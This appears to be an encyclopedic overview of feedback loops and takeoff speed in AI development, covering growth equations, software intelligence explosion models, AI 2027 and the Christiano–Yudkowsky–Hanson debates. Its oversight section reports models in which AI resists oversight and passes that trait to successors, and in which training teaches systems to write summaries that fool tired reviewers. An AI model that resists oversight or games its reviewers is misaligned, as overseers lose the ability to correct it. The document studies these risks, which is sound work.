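# Feedback loops and takeoff speed in the development of advanced AI

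## Feedback loops, growth curves and the meaning of takeoff

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their current systems to help build the next ones. The systems write training code, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train. If a better system speeds up this work, its successor arrives sooner or is more capable, and can then speed up the work again. This cycle is the research loop. The mathematician I. J. Good argued as early as 1965, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Many writers now use the phrase for AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues,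 2026) uses it only for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a much stronger claim.

The oversight loop involves how people, or AI systems they can rely on, find and correct unwanted behaviour in AI. Better AI can be harder to oversee, and weak oversight of one system can carry over into the next. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes one way this can happen. Developers train models partly on human approval. When a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary reads well, training counts the approval as a success, and the next version gets better at writing summaries that tired reviewers approve. The research loop can make this worse. According to a report quoted in *Into the mist* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, human oversight of AI research would probably decline as AI does more of that research, and faster progress would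 leave people less chance to notice trouble and step in.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI feeds back into its own development, which Cunningham and colleagues remark is arguably true of most technologies. People disagree about how strong the feedback loops are and how fast they run.

### Loops in general

In a reinforcing loop, a change causes further change in the same direction. For example, a larger savings balance earns more interest, which makes the balance larger still. The change can also be downward, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal frightens other customers into withdrawing. In a balancing loop, a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because a room is too warm.

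The research loop is reinforcing, while oversight contains both reinforcing and balancing loops. Correction is a balancing loop, because noticing bad behaviour and fixing its cause reduces that behaviour. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), correction fails where checking costs more than it is worth, as with reading every line of a huge AI-written code base. It also fails, whatever the budget, where the consequences appear too late or the work is too complex for anyone to judge. Oversight also contains a reinforcing loop that can either strengthen or weaken it. In *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a mathematical model from the research group EleutherAI, cooperative AI helps to build better oversight and cooperative successors, while AI that resists oversight helps to build successors that resist it too.

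When opposing effects act on a quantity, it often settles where they balance. If a bath's tap is running and its plug is out, the water rises and drains faster as it gets deeper, until the outflow matches the inflow and the level stops changing. A state like this, in which the effects balance, is called a fixed point. This one is stable, because the water returns to the same level after someone pours in an extra bucket. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable fixed point, because the slightest nudge makes it fall. A tipping point is an unstable fixed point with a different outcome on each side. For example, a chair leaned back on two legs drops forward onto all four if it is released before a certain angle, and falls over backward if it is released past that angle.

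EleutherAI's central run starts with 5 per cent of AI development work being uncooperative, meaning roughly that it resists oversight and passes the trait on. The share climbs and settles near 25 per cent, which is a fixed point. Under slightly more pessimistic assumptions, uncooperative work takes over entirely, and under modestly more optimistic ones it stays below 10 per cent. The outcome depends on the assumed rates, unlike in the chair example, where it depends on the starting angle. EleutherAI concedes that several of those rates rest on weak proxies, so the 25 per cent figure shouldn't be given much weight. How much the outcome varies with the assumptions is the more interesting result, and it is also a reason to distrust any single run.

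Delay makes corrections overshoot. In a shower with long pipes, people turn the tap, feel no change, turn it further, and then scald themselves. In a reinforcing loop, delay sets the pace of growth. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the howl builds in steps of that length. One turn of the research loop can take months or years. Ord calls the time each turn takes the generation time, and it limits how explosive the growth can become.

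### The growth equation

A common way to describe the research loop is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute (computing power) it takes to reach a given capability. If the compute needed halves, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues offer one simple measure. The training needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so on that measure A rose 700-fold. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A improves, and the constant k sets the overall pace. Most of the argument is about p, the growth exponent, which fixes how the speed of improvement responds to the level already reached. (Ord writes the exponent as r, a letter that other papers use for the returns to research: how many doublings of efficiency follow from one doubling of cumulative research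 effort. These are different numbers.)

With A = 1 at the start and k = 1, the equation gives the following curves.

| p | Growth | A at time t | Time taken by the first, second and third doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1 + t | 1, 2, 4 |
| ½ | quadratic | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 1 | exponential | e^t | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 2 | singular | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

At p = 0, past progress does not affect the speed of further progress. Between 0 and 1, past progress speeds up further progress, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before. At p = 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. Below 0, each advance slows the next, and growth is slower than linear.

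When p is above 1, A grows to infinity in a finite time. If p = 2, for example, the equation is dA/dt = A², and its solution starting from A = 1 is A = 1/(1 − t). A reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and infinity at t = 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on adds up to 1, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and growth of this sort is called singular growth.

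Raising p slightly above 1 makes little difference at first. At p = 1.1, A becomes infinite at t = 10, but at t = 1 it is only 2.87, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth. Anyone measuring a real process with ordinary noise would struggle to tell the two apart at that stage.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes A would actually reach infinity. Some physical or practical limit would bend the curve first, much as a population that grows exponentially eventually runs short of food and levels off. The claim is only that the curve may fit for a while, but A can grow a great deal in that time. If the p = 2 curve held until t = 0.99 and then went flat, A would still have risen a hundredfold, with most of the increase in the last tenth of the time.

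Ord also criticises the equation itself. If A is efficiency, the equation describes AI labour getting cheaper rather than AI getting more intelligent, though Ord allows that it may serve as a lower bound. And because the equation uses a power of A, it can produce only a singularity or growth that is exponential or slower. Other formulas give results in between. If dA/dt = A log A, for instance, A grows faster than any exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

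### How strong a loop is

To estimate p for a real research process, economists break the loop into links and estimate the elasticity of each one, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. The exponent p is itself an elasticity, because raising A by 1 per cent changes the speed of improvement by p per cent.

In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, A affects its own speed of improvement by two paths. On the direct path, past discoveries may make new ones easier by supplying tools, or harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. The other path runs through AI, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI does more of the research. The strength of each path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of parallel paths add together.

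As an invented example, suppose the direct path has an elasticity of 0.2, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. The path through AI then has an elasticity of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total is 0.6. When A doubles, improvements come about 1.5 times as fast, but because A is now twice as large, its percentage growth rate falls by about a quarter. If AI then becomes much more useful in research and the 0.5 rises to 1.25, the path through AI has an elasticity of 1.0 and the total is 1.2. Each doubling of A now raises its percentage growth rate by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes less time.

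The threshold is therefore a total of 1. Above it, acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising even if outside inputs, such as human labour and compute, stay fixed. Progress does not stop below the threshold, and companies that keep hiring researchers and buying chips can keep A growing exponentially, or faster, with a weak loop. Good's argument has a gap because AI could take over every task in AI research and the total could still fall short of 1 if new ideas become hard enough to find. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct path alone is well below 1.

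Elasticities change as a process goes on. If AI speeds up work on only one component of training, the total may exceed 1 until that component is no longer the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. When chips and data accumulate alongside A, because better AI earns money that buys more of both, the test uses a matrix of elasticities instead of a simple sum. Acceleration then sustains itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the strength of the whole system, exceeds 1.

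### What "fast" and "slow" mean

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. People describe takeoffs as fast or slow, but they don't all use the same measure.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by duration. According to Kokotajlo's note for the research project AI Impacts, Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration matters because it determines how long everyone else has to respond.

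Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* spells out that it is otherwise fast. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

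To check how unusual a fast takeoff would be, Kokotajlo looked for times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC with no earlier doubling that took 4,000 years or less. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though the records are sparse. The spread of farming therefore seems to count as fast on a scaled-up version of Christiano's test, even though it took thousands of years.

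The two measures can also give opposite results for AI. Suppose AI climbs from human level to far beyond it over twenty years, while regulators keep it out of most workplaces, then lift the bans all at once. World output might double in a year with no four-year doubling before it. That takeoff is slow by Bostrom's measure and fast by Christiano's. Suppose instead that AI a little below human level spreads through the economy and doubles world output in four years. One company's research loop then takes its systems from human level to far beyond it in a week. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's.

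Regulators aren't essential to the story. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes AI as a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest, so it barely shows in world output until it is nearly as large as everything else. A reply to the essay gives numbers for the case where AI output simply adds to human output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the total begins when AI output equals human output (2 units become 4). In the four years before, the total has grown from about 1 unit to 2, and ordinary human growth pushes that just past a doubling. Tripling is therefore almost exactly the borderline between a slow and a fast takeoff. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the total would have risen by only about an eighth in the four years before its first one-year doubling, leaving human growth aside. The reply adds that people and AI will probably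 make each other more productive, which would spread the gains out and push towards a slow takeoff.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI progress, distinguishes two kinds of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI improves, and impact takeoff is how quickly its effects on some part of the world grow. Davidson measures capabilities takeoff, which a summary from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines as the time from when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. The measure does not depend on whether employers actually use the AI.

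"Slow" has also come to mean "smooth", which is confusing because a takeoff without sudden jumps can still be over quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. Davidson forecasts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs to 100 per cent, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* suggests that a smooth takeoff would, on average, take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

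### Four views

There are four main positions on these feedback loops. Some people think software research alone could set off an intelligence explosion, without any additional chips. Others expect a gradual acceleration, driven mainly by chips, robots and the wider economy. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives rough timescales of 3 to 12 months for the software explosion and 5 to 20 years for the broader acceleration. Sceptics reply that the loop will stay weak because AI research depends on things AI cannot easily multiply, above all compute for experiments. A fourth group worries about the oversight loop, in which gains in capability weaken oversight and each generation of AI passes that weakness on to the next. This worry is compatible with any of the other three positions.

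They differ mostly on questions of fact. How much does doubling research effort improve efficiency, and can extra researchers make up for scarce compute? How much does AI speed up AI research now? How short can one cycle of the feedback loop become? Is oversight keeping pace with the systems it covers? Do competition, trust and regulation strengthen or restrain these loops?

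## The case that software research alone could cause an intelligence explosion

A company has to wait for factories to make more chips, but it can use a better training method immediately on the chips it already owns. If AI took over all the work of improving AI software, the feedback loop could therefore run without any new hardware. Software here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and the tools around a model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software intelligence explosion" to mean progress that keeps getting faster on a fixed stock of chips. They point out that this would undercut most proposals for regulating AI, because those proposals rely on tracking hardware. For example, a rule that requires safety tests above a certain amount of training compute would do little if developers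 could reach the same capability with a thousandth of that compute.

### Early versions of the argument

Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) starts from a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual work, including the design of machines. But each improvement may be smaller than the last. Suppose the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, as Good expected, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good gave no reason to rule this out. He was also too confident in forecasting that it was "more probable than not" that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

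In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what return an AI gets when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. The Chicago reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether a reaction sustains itself is therefore a separate question from how fast it runs, and the same is true of the research loop.

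Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. If intelligence became rapidly harder to improve, each step up should have taken natural selection far longer than the last. But in the fossil record, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection also couldn't use the brains it had produced to design the next ones, whereas an AI could use every gain immediately. Yudkowsky therefore expected any self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to improve very quickly, with little in between. He didn't think the AI had to meet Good's standard first. It would need to be good at building AI, but could still be poor at other things, such as charming people.

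The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but it concerns a different process. Yudkowsky accepts that the difficulty of improving brains by natural selection almost certainly follows a different curve from the difficulty of improving AI by engineering. He also accepts that selection for intelligence was probably getting stronger over the period, which would hide some of the growing difficulty. Other examples in the same paper point in different directions. Multiplying a chess program's computing power by a fixed factor adds only a constant amount to its rating. Intel's spending on chip research grew exponentially, but its chips improved even faster. Yudkowsky sensibly concludes that no single law covers all these cases, admits he has only vague qualitative predictions, and leaves the return curves as an open problem. The period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last years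 or seconds.

A year later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offered an equation. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, states it as the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists that effort. If the AI supplies the effort itself, so that optimization power rises in step with intelligence, then constant recalcitrance produces exponential growth. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, the two cancel and growth is linear. Singular growth requires recalcitrance to fall as the system improves. The equation fits all of these outcomes, and Bostrom gave no units for measuring either quantity to determine which outcome to expect.

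Bostrom gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low when AI reaches human level. For example, there might be cheap spare hardware to buy or a whole internet of text to read. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would surely have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Later events supported this objection, since developers trained language models on much of the public internet long before the models could do research. Another complaint in the same discussion was that Bostrom never estimated how much optimization power would grow.

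### The threshold

The modern argument starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = a L^λ A^(1 − β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and a is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, twice as many make it only 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

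Dividing both sides by A makes the contest between the two easier to see:

growth rate of A = a L^λ / A^β

The growth rate rises with labour and falls with past progress. For A to grow at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, so each doubling of L must go with λ/β doublings of A. When the workforce grows exponentially, cumulative research effort doubles as often as the workforce does. So λ/β is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once, which is r, the returns to research.

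As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring. With a fixed staff, the growth exponent p from the previous section is 1 − β, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. Full automation changes where the labour comes from. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, and better algorithms let the same chips do proportionally more research, then L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

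dA/dt = a (C × A)^λ A^(1 − β) = a C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With compute fixed, the factor a C^λ is constant, and the equation reduces to the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. Automation has added λ to the exponent, so p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1. Above that threshold, the loop keeps accelerating without additional chips or human researchers.

Two steps in this derivation are questionable. First, L = C × A assumes that every improvement lets the same chips run more copies of the AI. Yet most measurements of A concern the cost of training a model, not running it, and some improvements make a model smarter instead of cheaper. Eth and Davidson handle this by counting any gain as a doubling if it raises the AI's intellectual output as much as doubling the number of copies would. This preserves the algebra but requires a judgment about how many extra copies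 a smarter model is worth. The second questionable step is Jones's equation. Eth and Davidson defend its shape by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs fell by a steady percentage for each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. But that pattern comes from production, not research, and they accept that a mistake about the equation's shape could overturn their whole analysis.

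Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. This factor depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r depends on their ratio, so two processes with the same r can run at quite different speeds. In the table, r is 1.5 in every row and the first doubling takes one year.

| λ | β | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | All doublings |
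|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 79% | 4.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 87% | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 93% | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |

Growth is singular in all three rows. The infinite series of doublings takes about 7.7 years with λ at 0.6 and about 14.9 with λ at 0.3. A forecaster who knows only r can therefore tell whether progress accelerates but not how fast. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it took a month instead of a year, every time in the table would be one-twelfth as long.

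### Whether research passes it

Eth and Davidson use a toy example to answer the usual objection to an intelligence explosion, which is that researchers find the easy ideas first. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they need three papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress fizzles out only if the work needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of AI researchers.

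This is a good reply, and it shifts the dispute to the value of r. Eth and Davidson use past data on AI and other software, which a later section examines, to guess that r is currently between about 1 and 4. Researchers had more and more compute for experiments in the years those data cover, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where compute is fixed. The threshold is inside that range, so it is fair for them to call an explosion "at least decently likely" and claim no more.

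Eth and Davidson also expect a jump in speed before any acceleration starts. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that can train such a model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Those copies might do the work of far fewer researchers, because the first AI able to do the whole job might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the doubling time of software efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two months.

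One calculation starts with a software doubling time of one month and compares different values of r. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, perhaps as much as AI now gains in a year from software and hardware together. So even if each doubling took longer than the last, there would be a year of rapid progress at a point when AI can already do all AI research. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

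Those figures assume no crowding, which would slow the doublings considerably. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the whole series takes less than three months without crowding, but nearly eight if λ is 0.3.

Software progress must eventually reach a limit, because no program could make a pocket calculator do expert work. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level. Humans are presumably the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which doesn't suggest that they are close to the maximum possible intelligence. Training the first fully automated researcher will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient. It is unknown how quickly r would fall as software approached the limit.

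They also raise the odd possibility that people could hold r close to 1. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when cases rose and lifted them when cases fell. Similarly, if developers and governments added barriers when AI progress looked alarming and removed them when it looked slow, growth might stay roughly exponential. This balancing loop would restrain the reinforcing one only if people could see the acceleration in time.

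### How fast and how far

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate the size of an explosion. The paper comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its simulation starts at full automation, which they define more concretely than Eth and Davidson did. AI replaces every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much intellectual labour. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe and that the compute for research stays constant.

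Forethought adds one thing to the derivation above. Research needs experiments as well as thought, and the model gives labour and compute equal weight. This halves the effect of extra labour, so a λ of 0.6 becomes 0.3. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges, many times over:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
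| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ, after allowing for compute | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up draws on several rough methods. Five AI researchers gave answers that imply about 10 times faster software progress when asked directly, and 28 times faster when asked about separate sources of speed-up. A simple calculation gives 15 by multiplying two effects. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because they crowd one another, while making each one 30 times faster avoids crowding and multiplies it by 5.5. Forethought settled on a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have taken some of the easy gains.

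The ceiling is the most speculative input. Forethought guesses that training the first automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, give or take a factor of 100. It then adds guesses about how far human learning falls short of the ideal. For example, a brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections but takes in only about a billion data points in thirty years, far too few by the standards of language models. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the simulation, r drops by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

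Forethought reports the results as years of ordinary AI progress compressed into a shorter time. It assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute, so matching three years of overall AI progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress.

| AI progress | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
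| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent in a version of the simulation where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, though that version also uses more generous values for r and the ceiling.

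The feedback loop contributes less to these numbers than the word "explosion" suggests. At the median values, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, so p is only 1.05. Each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, and ten doublings at that rate would make progress 1.4 times as fast, compared with the eightfold jump at the start. r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily, dropping below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after which progress slows.

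The 60 per cent figure does not depend on progress accelerating after the initial speed-up. If the pace of software progress jumps once and then stays constant, it must jump at least sixfold to fit six years of software progress into one, and Forethought's range of speed-ups gives that a 60 per cent chance. The feedback loop does matter for fitting the same progress into four months. A constant pace would have to be 18 times the old one, which has a chance of about 21 per cent, while the full simulation puts the chance of progress that fast at about 40 per cent. So r mostly affects how sharp the burst of progress is. Whether a year brings three years' worth of progress depends much more on the initial speed-up, for which the evidence is a handful of interviews and an equation with estimated exponents.

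Forethought warns of "garbage in, garbage out" and says that it doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers. Its estimate of r starts at 1.4, a figure measured from progress in image recognition. Forethought doubles this because better training makes models more capable as well as more efficient, then multiplies by 1.45 for improvements made after the main training run, to get about 4. It cuts the figure to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer find easy ideas at each new scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 for progress made before full automation arrives. Forethought has a reason for each adjustment, but the sizes are largely guesswork. Leaving out the factor of 1.45 alone would put the final figure at about 0.8, below the threshold.

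The simulation also leaves out factors that could make progress faster or slower. More chips would speed up progress, as would a new kind of AI that superhuman researchers might discover. But the current approach could also stop yielding gains soon after full automation. Forethought's summary seems about right for a calculation of this kind: averaged over a year, progress could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but thirty times would require a major change in how AI works.

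### Forecasts built on milestones

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, reached a faster forecast using a different method. According to Forethought, it relied less on estimates of r and more on how long human researchers would need to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance. It then shortened that time using estimates of how much AI speeds up the work. For instance, a step that would take people ten years takes six months if AI makes research 20 times as fast. Forethought cites AI 2027 speed-ups of 5 times for AI that matches the best human programmers, and 417 times for AI that also matches the best human researchers. Forethought's own model gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of an explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

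In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the AI 2027 scenario was meant to be as plausible as possible while being highly detailed. Its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. Any scenario that detailed is unlikely to come true in full.

In December 2025, the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecasting method behind the scenario with its *AI Futures Model*. The new model follows AI through a series of milestones. An Automated Coder can do all of a company's programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also match the best human at "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions, pick informative experiments and learn from the results. At that point AI research is fully automated. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence, which at virtually every intellectual task must be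 twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

Better research taste is the software view's best answer to the worry about scarce compute. Once AI does all the coding, writing code faster helps little because the supply of chips limits how many experiments can be run. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with the same number of experiments. The group calls this a taste-only singularity. It involves the same comparison between λ and β, except that the researchers get better instead of more numerous. In some runs of the model, AI goes from full automation to superintelligence in months. In others, progress slows and reaching superintelligence requires more compute. The outcome depends on how quickly taste improves with further research,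 and there is very little direct evidence on that.

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26 per cent chance that AI gets from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 per cent chance that it does so in under three years. Lifland's own forecasts, which allow for what the model omits, are 30 and 60 per cent. Lifland raises the three-year figure mainly to account for the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, so the increase shouldn't count as support for an explosion through software alone. The 30 per cent forecast for under a year is fairly moderate for someone who co-wrote AI 2027. Kokotajlo calls the model the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on dates.

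The dates have also moved considerably. The December model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's AI 2027 model had. The group attributes more of this shift to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research than to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed some of the delay, moving Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. Later in 2026, the group shortened its timelines slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them.

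## The case for a gradual takeoff through hardware and the wider economy

Lifland's three-year forecast depends partly on automated chip-making and growth in the wider economy. People who expect a gradual takeoff think these slower processes will matter most. AI progress needs chips, data and money as well as algorithms, and many companies in several countries supply these inputs. They therefore expect the effects to build over years, in visible steps. "Gradual" is relative, though, since even Christiano's "slow" takeoff has the world economy doubling in four years.

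### Weaker systems first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that someone will build a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI before anyone builds the real thing, because the worse version is easier to build. The worse version would still transform the world, with almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power for its owners. The extremely capable system would then arrive in a world that its predecessors had already changed. Christiano also argued that if training an AI that could take over the world is worth some huge sum, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half as much on one that could merely earn enormous profits.

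In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says this reasoning has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds the example of British economic output, which followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. But a smooth national total can hide sudden changes in particular trades, so the British example is better evidence about economies than about individual inventions.

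Christiano thinks the best argument against a gradual takeoff comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, yet they have no science or industry. If the last AI before human level is about as useful as a chimpanzee, it won't transform anything. Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for the ability to do science, but AI developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so a system slightly below human level should be only slightly less useful. Most of his other replies take the same form. For instance, before an AI can improve itself quickly, a worse one will improve itself slowly.

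Even this takeoff ends very fast. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again after another three. The takeoff is gradual because progress before that is slower. Christiano thinks that when AI's contribution to research overtakes that of humans, AI would take something like a year to become twice as useful, rather than a few weeks.

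Yudkowsky agreed that weaker systems would come first, but denied that their effects would be almost as large as those of the stronger systems that followed. For example, no currency a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, a nuclear reactor with a k of 0.999 is almost the same machine as one with a k of 1.001, but only the second sustains a chain reaction. Regulation could also limit the economic effects of weaker AI. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference to patients if most of the delay comes from approval. World output might then stay on its usual path until a system arrived that could get around such obstacles.

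The point about regulation is a good objection to Christiano's test, which looks only at world output. It weakens the prediction that people will see powerful AI coming less, since regulators can hardly delay a technology that nobody has noticed. The reactor comparison is weaker than it looks, because an exponent just above 1 in the growth equation makes little difference at first. Another of Christiano's predictions, from 2021, has held up well. He expected poor coding assistants to give way to slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened.

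### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson argued against a narrower idea, that one team or one machine could suddenly race ahead of everyone else. He and Yudkowsky debated it on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson notes that tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve very quickly, but these bursts usually end soon. Hanson counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

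Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps such a burst private until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. The closest real case was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in what Hanson calls the most powerful invention of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools hadn't made it radically more productive even at making tools. Hanson thinks this is because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

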